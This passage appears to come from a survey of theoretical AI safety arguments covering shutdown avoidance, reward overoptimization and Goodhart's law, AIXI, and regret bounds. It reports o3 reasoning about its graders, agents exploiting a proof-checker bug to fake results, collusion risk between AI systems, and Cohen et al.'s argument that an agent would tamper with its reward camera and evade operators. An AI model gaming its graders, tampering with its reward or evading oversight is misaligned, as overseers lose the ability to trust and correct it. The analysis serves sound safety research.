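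The results also bear on Krakovna and Kramar's random draw, because training seems to favour particular members of the training-compatible set. "Do what the grader rewards" belongs to the set by construction, and o3's training moved steadily towards it. Counting the set's members cannot show which ones training favours.

Whether a model that seeks approval would accept shutdown depends on its motive. A model that wants approval for its own sake would switch itself off if it believed that the grader rewards switching off. The dangerous case is a model that seeks approval as a means to other goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) argues that a policy with broad misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize misbehavior. Under this argument, the reward it earned would reinforce those goals, and it would seek power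 more directly once it noticed that training had ended. The argument doesn't assume an optimal policy, but it does assume that the learned goals are broad and misaligned, which the experiments on o3 did not establish.

### Varying the goal at fixed capability

The retargetability claim can be tested directly. Researchers would train many copies of one model, with the same training budget, in one environment that has an off switch and several other lasting outcomes. The copies would differ only in which outcome earns which reward. After checking that the copies are about equally skilled, the researchers would put each one in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and count how many carry on. The same experiment can test for resource-gathering if some outcomes lie behind a locked door and the key earns no reward in itself. The researchers would then count the copies that pick up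 the key anyway.

With three other outcomes and random rewards, 75% of the copies would avoid shutdown if they were exactly optimal. If each copy instead loses at most 0.1 per step and always makes the same choice, the share would be between 65% and 84%, going by the illustration above. With nine other outcomes, 90% of exactly optimal copies would avoid shutdown. If the share stayed flat as the researchers added outcomes, that would be evidence against transfer to trained policies. It would also be evidence against transfer if all the copies accepted shutdown whatever their training had rewarded, because such a training process is not retargetable. Repeating the experiment with a more capable model would test Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that better learners are more retargetable.

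Comparing existing language models can't replace this experiment, because the models differ in skill and data as well as training goals. The researchers would also need a second group of copies trained on goals developers actually set, including finishing a task unless told to stop. If shuffled goals produced avoidance and developers' goals did not, the theorem would hold for trained policies but would poorly predict how deployed ones behave.

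## Maximizing an imperfect reward: the limit and the measured curve

Developers select a trained system for the reward it earns, whatever it ends up pursuing. That reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Researchers have proved theorems about systems that maximize a proxy completely, and have measured what happens as systems approach that limit.

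### What complete optimization does to a proxy

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a recommendation system where the designer's true utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

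Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and that nothing can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards what the proxy counts, true utility rises and then falls:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
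| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Gaining the last 0.14 of proxy reward lowers true utility by 1.86. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also give a necessary and sufficient condition for unlimited loss, which is roughly that true utility cannot stay above any fixed level while an attribute goes to positive or negative infinity. Under that condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

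The proof assumes that all the attributes compete for one resource, that more of each is always better, that the proxy never changes, and that the system optimizes it completely. The result also depends heavily on the provision about how far an attribute can fall. If all four values start at 2, complete optimization raises true utility from 8 to 14.14, so the designer is better off with the flawed proxy than without it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a designer who keeps updating the proxy can gain, at least in theory.

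In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse et al. (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. When policies may randomize freely, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where one of the two reward functions is constant or both rank all policies identically.

The three-room robot shows why randomizing matters. With γ = 0.9, and counting the reward for the present state, the return is 10 for staying in room A, 17.2 for going to room C and 1 for pressing the off switch. A proxy that gives a reward of 3 for room C instead of 2 changes these returns to 10, 25.3 and 1, which leaves the order intact. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between going to C and switching off, its true return averages 9.1, which is worse than staying in A. Because the proxy overstates the reward for room C, it ranks the coin toss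 above staying in A, with an average return of 13.15. Non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies.

A single bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, so the theorem doesn't imply that maximizing the proxy does harm. For example, the policy that maximizes this robot's proxy goes to room C, which is also best under the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition closer to practical worries. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts the proxy as hacked only if maximizing it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

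Even a small error in the proxy can cause severe harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment in which reaching the goal gives a large reward M but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy also gives a small reward for a state that is only a means to the goal, the agent can average M/20 by staying there. This is more than it would average by reaching the goal, so the policy that maximizes the proxy never reaches it.

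### The measured curve

Developers often train language models on a proxy reward learned from human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimizing a proxy affects the true reward. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

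They applied two kinds of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the optimized policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and for best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold scores:

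- best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model. For best-of-n, the slope of true reward is α − 2βd, so true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level of zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and returns to zero at e (about 2.72) times that distance.

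As an illustration, let α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per question:

| Answers per question, n | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 4.44 | 0.50 |

Most of the gain comes from the first hundred answers, and the decline is slow. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.79 when d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, which corresponds to about 20 nats.

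Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It then predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. But reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce a similar effect, so a divergence that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

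Both formulas fall without bound as d grows, but a fit to data spanning a few nats can't show that the true reward does too. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward, and a win rate can't fall below zero, so neither curve can hold in the limit. The measurements support only a peak and a decline over the range tested.

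The formula also suggests why updating the proxy helps. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward is βd log k higher than it would be with one round. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds would raise it from 1.79 to 3.03. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions and expected the result to fail once the rounds became too short.

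### Heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. It shows that the outcome in the limit can be good or bad, depending on how often the starting policy produces answers with very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in t.

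Suppose a policy shifts a share 1/t of its answers to ones whose error exceeds t. This raises the average proxy reward by 1 to 1.5 in every row below, but the divergence it costs depends on the tail:

| Threshold t | Share of answers shifted | Cost in nats if errors exceed t with probability 1/t³ (heavy) | Cost in nats if the probability is exp(−t) (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
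| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

If the proxy's errors have heavy tails, a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point, and its true utility stays at the starting level. Developers commonly add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model near its starting point, but the penalty does not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors instead have light tails and are independent of utility, and utility has no upper bound, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty shrinks to zero.

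They then examined two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of sampled texts and searching for inputs with unusually high scores. The results were consistent with light tails. If a policy used the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time, it would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and gained less than 0.03 in reward. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen true reward decline. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors are not independent of utility, because answers that the proxy overrates tend to be worse ones. Their counterexample shows that light tails without independence don't make a proxy safe to maximize. If errors are light-tailed and average zero but occur only in answers of middling utility, extreme selection brings true utility back to its average.

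### Stopping early

If true reward rises before it falls, stopping training early could prevent the fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop. Like Turner and colleagues, they describe each policy by its visit distribution, and they treat a reward function as a direction in the space of these distributions. The available distributions form a solid with flat faces. Training moves in the proxy's direction until it meets a face, then slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, the first stretch raises both. After a turn, the path may lower the true reward.

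"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" optimized proxy rewards in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell. In the rest, it did not, so an imperfect proxy was often harmless even under strong optimization.

The stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It stops training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. That threshold is half the greatest rate for θ = 30° and about a sixth for θ = 10°. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

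*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ties the stopping point for language models to the amount of preference data. In its simplified model, the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one question. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, no policy can gain more than σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}). Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this bound. If p is 1%, the bound stops rising at about 6.4 nats with 30,000 comparisons and about 8.7 nats with 300,000, so ten times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 17%.

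Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on Qwen3, a recent family of open models, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Adding noise to the labels weakened the fit slightly. They optimized by selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written, and they used no human judgments, so they have not yet measured a full training run.

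### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't know how heavy the tail of the proxy's error is, because they can't express their true goal as a formula. The tail determines whether strong optimization helps or harms. Maier and colleagues consider harm a plausible default and call for a principled limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI systems.

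This is too strong as a general claim. Gao and colleagues predicted true reward well past the range of their data, and they could predict the height of the peak for proxy models of different sizes. They could do so only because their gold model scored every answer, and Aouad and colleagues also found their peaks from gold scores. Real developers have no gold model, but they can ask experts to judge samples, which doesn't require a formula for the goal. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ this way.

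Sampling is least reliable in the tails, where Maier and colleagues' argument is strongest. Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of the length they searched, so they could not rule out rare, enormous errors. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the fitted trends might not hold for models that could. OpenAI's o3, which reasoned about its graders during training, is closer to being such a model.

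The step from "unknown" to "harmful by default" is weaker, since ignorance about a tail is not evidence that it is heavy. The mathematical results behind it cover only particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but if, as they assume, nobody can estimate the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a margin is wide enough.

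Developers could test the claim by repeating Gao and colleagues' advance prediction with human experts in place of the gold model. The experts would judge answers from several early stages of a training run without seeing the proxy's scores. The developers would then fit the curve, publish the predicted peak and continue training past it. If true reward peaked about where they predicted, the claim would be false for that kind of training. If true reward fell sharply well before the predicted peak, especially in a model that had begun to exploit its grader, that would be the evidence Maier and colleagues' argument now lacks.

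## AIXI and arguments from a universal agent

The optimal policies in Turner and colleagues' theorem correctly account for where every action leads, so they have nothing to learn. AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, has unlimited computing power, but it starts out knowing nothing about its environment and learns as it acts. Several arguments about superintelligence start from what such an agent would do.

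### Programs as hypotheses

At each step AIXI chooses an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It treats every computer program that turns actions into percepts as a hypothesis about its environment. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting, known as Solomonoff's prior, in 1964. It formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

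When a percept arrives, AIXI discards every program that would have produced a different one and rescales the weights of the rest, as Bayes' rule requires. The probability of receiving percepts e after actions a is

ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p that answers a with e.

AIXI follows the policy π that has the highest average return under the same weights:

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) × (return of π in the environment that p computes), summed over all programs p.

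Suppose that only three programs exist, and that a machine has two buttons. All three programs predict a reward of 0.5 for every press of the left button, but their predictions for the right button differ.

| What the right button pays | Program length | Weight | Starting probability | Probability after one press that pays 0 | Reward over ten steps under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 57% | 80% | 4 |
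| Always 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 29% | 0% | 10 |
| 0 the first time, then 1 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 14% | 20% | 9 |

An agent that acts only once should press left, which gives a reward of 0.5, because the right button gives 0.29 on average. With ten steps, always pressing left earns 5. The best plan is to press right first and keep pressing it if it gives a reward. If it doesn't, going back to left for the remaining nine steps earns 4.5, while trying right again earns 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 on average. The agent therefore tries right again and switches to left only after a second failure. This plan earns 6.43 on average.

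The agent tries the right button because the information is worth more than the reward it gives up, so it needs no separate rule for exploring. AIXI reasons the same way over all programs at once. No computer can do this, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce its next output.

### How much depends on the prior

No agent achieves a higher average reward than AIXI over all computable environments under Solomonoff's weights, and Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Other agents can still do better in individual environments. In the table's first row, AIXI earns 4, but ignoring the right button would have earned 5. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same weighted average, the Legg-Hutter score, as a measure of machine intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

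The weights depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because a fixed translator can turn programs in one language into programs in the other, so changing the language changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

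The two-button example shows why. Add a fourth program, in which the left button gives a reward of 1/2 until the agent presses the right one, after which neither button ever gives a reward again. Suppose this program is one bit long in the chosen language. Its weight is then 1/2, and its starting probability is 53%. Trying the right button now gives an average total reward of 3 over ten steps, against 5 for always pressing left, so the agent never tries it. A longer life does not help, since the average reward from exploring approaches 1/3 per step, while pressing left always gives 1/2. Evidence does not help either, because all four programs predict the same reward for the left button, so their probabilities never change.

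Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic and show that one exists for any computable policy. Their proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1. For any small ε, they construct a prior under which AIXI follows the chosen policy as long as it expects that policy to earn more than ε on average. With ε = 0.01, AIXI never expects to earn more than 0.0099 on average by deviating. If the chosen policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI makes the same predictions and does worse than random guessing. The exception is an agent that considers only the next reward, because the prospect of losing later rewards cannot deter it.

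Pareto optimality is a weaker standard, which a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI meets it, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy does, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, the two must choose differently after some history. Another computable environment reproduces that history and then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that chooses as A does, and 0 forever to any other. B does worse than A there. Since this holds for any B, A is Pareto optimal, even if it always does nothing.

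One defence is that dogmatic languages are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that we should consider them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language. One could require short translators to and from some reference language, but somebody has to choose the reference. The requirement is also loose, since for ε = 0.01 the dogmatic language needs at most seven extra bits to run programs from the ordinary one.

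Some guarantees still hold. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but not of those it avoids. In an MDP where no mistake is permanent, its performance approaches the optimum if it plans further and further ahead over time. Rules that force extra exploration give a guarantee in any language, but they make the agent run experiments that it expects to lose reward or be dangerous.

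An argument that starts from "AIXI would do X" therefore also needs a claim about the prior. For trained networks, the nearest counterpart of the programming language is whatever the architecture, training data and learning algorithm make easy to learn. Developers can study that by experiment but can't derive it from the theory of AIXI.

### Would such an agent take over its own reward?

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter write in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) that reinforcement learning gives agents a dangerous incentive to gain power over the process that provides their reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne give a full argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022).

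They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number in front of the camera. The agent could test them by holding a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If it is rewarded for the number on the paper, its best plan from then on is to keep a "1" in front of the camera and stop anyone from removing it.

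The argument rests on six assumptions, which the table gives in paraphrase.

| Assumption | For AIXI | For a trained system |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | True by definition | A claim about capability |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts accordingly | True by definition | A claim about how it makes decisions |
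| It has no strong bias towards the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis | Depends on the prior | A claim about what networks tend to learn |
| A test that tells the two apart costs little | Depends on the prior and the set-up | Depends on how people deploy it |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | A claim about the world | The same claim |
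| An advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in a game it is possible to win | Reasonable, with a good prior | A claim about capability |

Only the first two follow from AIXI's definition. A small calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what the next two require. Suppose the box usually shows 0.5 and the agent will act for 1,000 steps. If the box hypothesis is true, the agent wastes one step on the test and loses 0.5. If the camera hypothesis is true, it gains 0.5 at each step, or 500 in all. The test is therefore worthwhile if the odds of the camera hypothesis are better than 1 to 1,000. Under Solomonoff's prior they are, unless the camera program is at least ten bits longer than the box program. Each doubling of the number of steps offsets one more bit, so only a very strong bias toward the box hypothesis would keep an agent that plans far ahead from running the test.

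This result changes if the agent considers a third hypothesis, that blocking the camera will permanently end its reward. If it finds this as likely as the camera hypothesis, the possible loss cancels the possible gain. Operators can make the third hypothesis true by watching the camera and switching off any agent that tampers with it. The assumption that the agent loses little by testing therefore fails for an agent that expects to be caught, and the argument then depends on its last two assumptions, under which a sufficiently advanced agent finds a way around its operators. These are much harder to defend from theory, because the absence of an impossibility proof is weak evidence that something is feasible, and even weaker evidence that an agent could do it before anyone noticed. Cohen limits the argument to systems capable enough to take over the world, and does not claim that human-level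 systems pose this danger.

Critics have also objected that an agent can understand its reward without pursuing it. A monk may know that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and refuse it because that reward would change what he wants. Cohen answers that the argument applies to any agent that refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes and then pursues success, whatever its deeper motives. This answer is valid, but Turner disputes that trained policies meet this condition. AIXI meets it because Hutter defined AIXI as a maximizer of reward. The experiments on o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can push a language model towards meeting it in coding tasks, at least before safety training.

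Genewein and colleagues describe a more direct test from 2026, in which researchers had a group of AI agents prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became hard, one agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The technique spread quickly, but other agents pointed out the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott. The agents that cheated interfered with their own scoring even though nothing guaranteed that they planned ideally, which supports the argument's practical concern. The whistleblowers could have cheated too but didn't, so opportunity alone did not predict which agents would cheat.

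Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that, if all six assumptions hold, deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The agent would never be completely sure that its reward was secure, so it would always have a use for more resources. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, it would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

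AIXI's use of reward is a modelling choice. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) agree in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, and they extend the theory to agents with other utility functions. They note that developers train frontier models mainly to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role. Replacing reward with a general utility function doesn't remove the problem by itself. Utility in their framework still depends on the agent's actions and percepts, so an agent could raise it by arranging what it perceives.

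### A player outside the game

AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives percepts from it, but AIXI is not part of that environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a second 2025 paper by Wyeth and Hutter, compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen and doesn't suppose that the game is simulating the player. Nothing in the game can overwrite the player's policy. But real AI systems run on hardware inside the world they act on. If a robot controlled by AIXI melted its own processor, the theory would still describe AIXI as choosing actions afterwards.

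*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses AIXI as its example of an agent that reasons about an uncertain environment separate from itself. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so its hypotheses include no world that contains itself or another AIXI. If two AIXIs play the prisoner's dilemma, each looks for a program that explains the other's moves, but the true explanation is not among its hypotheses. The theorems that guarantee accurate prediction assume that it is, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

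Even AIXI's expectations about its own shutdown depend on interpretation. Some of the programs it uses to predict percepts stop producing them after a while, and some theorists read the probability of this as the chance of death, equivalent to a reward of zero from then on. *Value Under Ignorance* gives an example in which one action always pays 1, while another pays 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. With a discount factor of 1/2, always choosing the first is worth 1 and always choosing the second is worth only 2/3. If all rewards were negative, zero would be an improvement and the agent would seek shutdown. Subtracting a constant from every reward can thus turn an agent that avoids shutdown into one that seeks it. Krakovna and Kramar needed a similar assumption when they ruled out negative rewards.

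### Repairs from 2025

The most direct repair is to make AIXI predict its own actions as well as its percepts, using one universal distribution for the whole sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and test it in a very simple world where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the joint model never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action. The model's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and rescaling them to add up to 1 fixes the failure for every deterministic environment. Whether anything similar works for stochastic environments is an open problem.

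The failure is a worst case. The troublesome action sequences are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose one, so we don't know whether it would behave badly in practice.

An older repair, from MIRI in 2015, uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. It answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An AIXI that uses such programs as hypotheses is no harder to compute than the worlds it reasons about, so those worlds can contain other agents of its kind. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. A procedure can approximate the oracle through successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though nobody can tell when they have settled. The main weakness is that the agent still has unlimited computation, which leaves it unclear how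 the approach handles self-improvement.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with self-prediction. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they use their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Solomonoff's prior encourages this, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The paper proves that such agents come to predict one another consistently and approach a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its beliefs about a world that contains it.

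A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability q. It then expects 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two exact copies cooperate, while two of the perfectly rational players of standard game theory defect. Both pairs consist of ideal agents with unlimited computation, but they make opposite choices because only one of the idealizations puts the agent inside the world.

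This kind of cooperation is desirable between negotiating parties, but it raises the risk that AI systems checking each other will collude. Meulemans and colleagues see their theory as a model of current AI agents, because language models also predict actions and percepts together. Researchers could test this by having copies of a language model play the game, varying the stated probability that the other player thinks as they do, and recording whether cooperation starts near 71%.

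### AIXI as a ceiling

Genewein and colleagues place AIXI at the upper end of a scale based on the Legg-Hutter score. Human-level general intelligence is a point on this scale, and superintelligence lies well above it. They informally define superintelligence as the ability to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its real-world counterpart is a network architecture together with its training method. A trained language model is comparable only to an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialized network may still beat AIXI on any particular benchmark, but AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the range of tasks grows.

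The ceiling also gives little guidance about specific abilities. Even a superintelligence could not run Shannon's perfect chess program, but modern programs beat the best human players without playing perfectly. Genewein and colleagues conclude that theoretical limits often hold exactly but rule out very little, because good approximations may take far less computation than exact answers.

AIXI has computable approximations, and some are guaranteed to improve with more computation. Brute-force versions run through all programs up to some length. Each additional bit of length doubles the work, since there are about a billion sequences of 30 bits and about 10¹⁸ of 60 bits. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a more efficient version that learned small games, including a simplified poker and a partly hidden Pac-Man. Methods of this kind have not scaled to the tasks that language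 models perform, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI's theory is not the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not specify how to build a modern engine.

Genewein and colleagues also argue that current methods may be approaching AIXI by another route. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text from much of the internet. Good prediction is equivalent to good compression, so pretraining can count as a resource-limited version of Solomonoff's method. Recent theory suggests that an agent could rely on a sufficiently good predictor for most of what AIXI does, if it also had a way to plan. Search and deliberation at the time of use might supply the planning. They describe these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive. They leave open how close today's agent software, or reinforcement learning after pretraining, comes to AIXI's kind of planning.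 They also note that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

### Is training heading towards this limit?

Researchers could test the prediction half of the claim by picking a random 40-bit program and using it to generate a long sequence. They would score a predictor by its loss in bits, which is 1 for each symbol it can only guess by tossing a coin. A predictor that gives the program a weight of 2^(−40) loses at most 40 bits, however long the sequence is. A language model that approached this ideal might lose more than 40 bits while it worked out the pattern, since its implicit "language" differs from the experimenters', but it would lose almost nothing afterwards. If larger models kept losing bits in proportion to the sequence's length, even for simple programs, that would be evidence against the claim.

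A standard encryption program with a random key can generate an endless stream of bits from a few thousand bits of program and key. The ideal predictor loses at most those few thousand bits and then predicts the rest of the stream perfectly. No known practical method predicts the stream better than guessing, and a larger training run would not change that. AIXI is the limit reached by making computation infinite before anything else. Real training increases data and computation together, so it can at most approach an ideal predictor with limited computation. Ngo's complaint that AIXI is brute-force search fits this case, because the ideal predictor tries every key.

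Planning needs its own test, since a good predictor may still choose badly. Researchers could give a model the two-button machine with the starting probabilities in the table, vary the number of steps, and compare its choices with those of an ideal agent. An ideal agent ignores the right button if it has only one or two steps, tries it once if it has three or four, and tries it a second time after a failure if it has six or more. To test the argument about reward, researchers could add a simulated camera and a sheet of paper. An agent like the one Cohen et al. describe would test the camera more often as its future grew longer and less often as the risk of detection rose. If capable models left the camera alone however long the future and however small the risk, they would not meet the argument's conditions, and researchers would have to find out whether the models had missed the possibility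 or understood it and chosen not to act on it.

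## Regret bounds for agents that must learn

AIXI's definition does not guarantee that the agent will do well in its actual environment by any particular time. A regret bound is a theorem that caps a particular learning algorithm's regret, its shortfall from the best policy in hindsight, over a stated time and in every environment of some class. The learner starts out ignorant, makes mistakes and has finite time to improve, so it is a better model of a trained system than an agent that is optimal from the start.

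### Ten levers

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with several levers. Suppose it has ten levers, each paying between 0 and 1 with a fixed average that the learner doesn't know. The best policy in hindsight always pulls the lever with the highest average. Good algorithms have a regret of order √(10T) after T pulls, whatever the averages are. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 100 after 1,000 pulls, or 0.1 per pull. After a million pulls the total is about 3,200, but only 0.003 per pull. Theorists call such regret sublinear because it grows more slowly than T.

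The formula reflects how long it takes to notice a difference. Suppose nine levers have an average reward of 0.5 and one has an average of 0.6. Because rewards are noisy, detecting the gap of 0.1 takes roughly 1/0.1² = 100 pulls of each lever, or 1,000 in all. A learner with only 1,000 pulls may therefore lose 0.1 on most of them. This gap is about the worst case, because a wider one would be quicker to detect and a narrower one would mean a smaller loss per pull.

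The size of the regret depends on which oracle the learner is compared with. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes an oracle that knows the true environment from one that knows only the learner's prior. On the two-button machine used earlier to illustrate AIXI, an oracle that knew which program was running would average 7 over ten steps, compared with 6.43 for the ideal plan and 5 for always pressing the left button. Always pressing left therefore has a regret of 2, of which 0.57 is unavoidable without knowing the program and 1.43 comes from planning badly.

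### Two unmarked doors

Pulling a bad lever loses reward on only one step, but some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a corridor ends in two unmarked doors, and each locks behind whoever goes through it. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other to a room that never gives any. Over T steps, an agent that opens the left door with probability p has an average regret of (1 − p)T if the good room is on the left and pT if it is on the right. Whatever p is, one of these is at least T/2. Giving the agent a reward of 0.5 for each step it waits in the corridor doesn't help, since waiting forever also leads to a regret of T/2.

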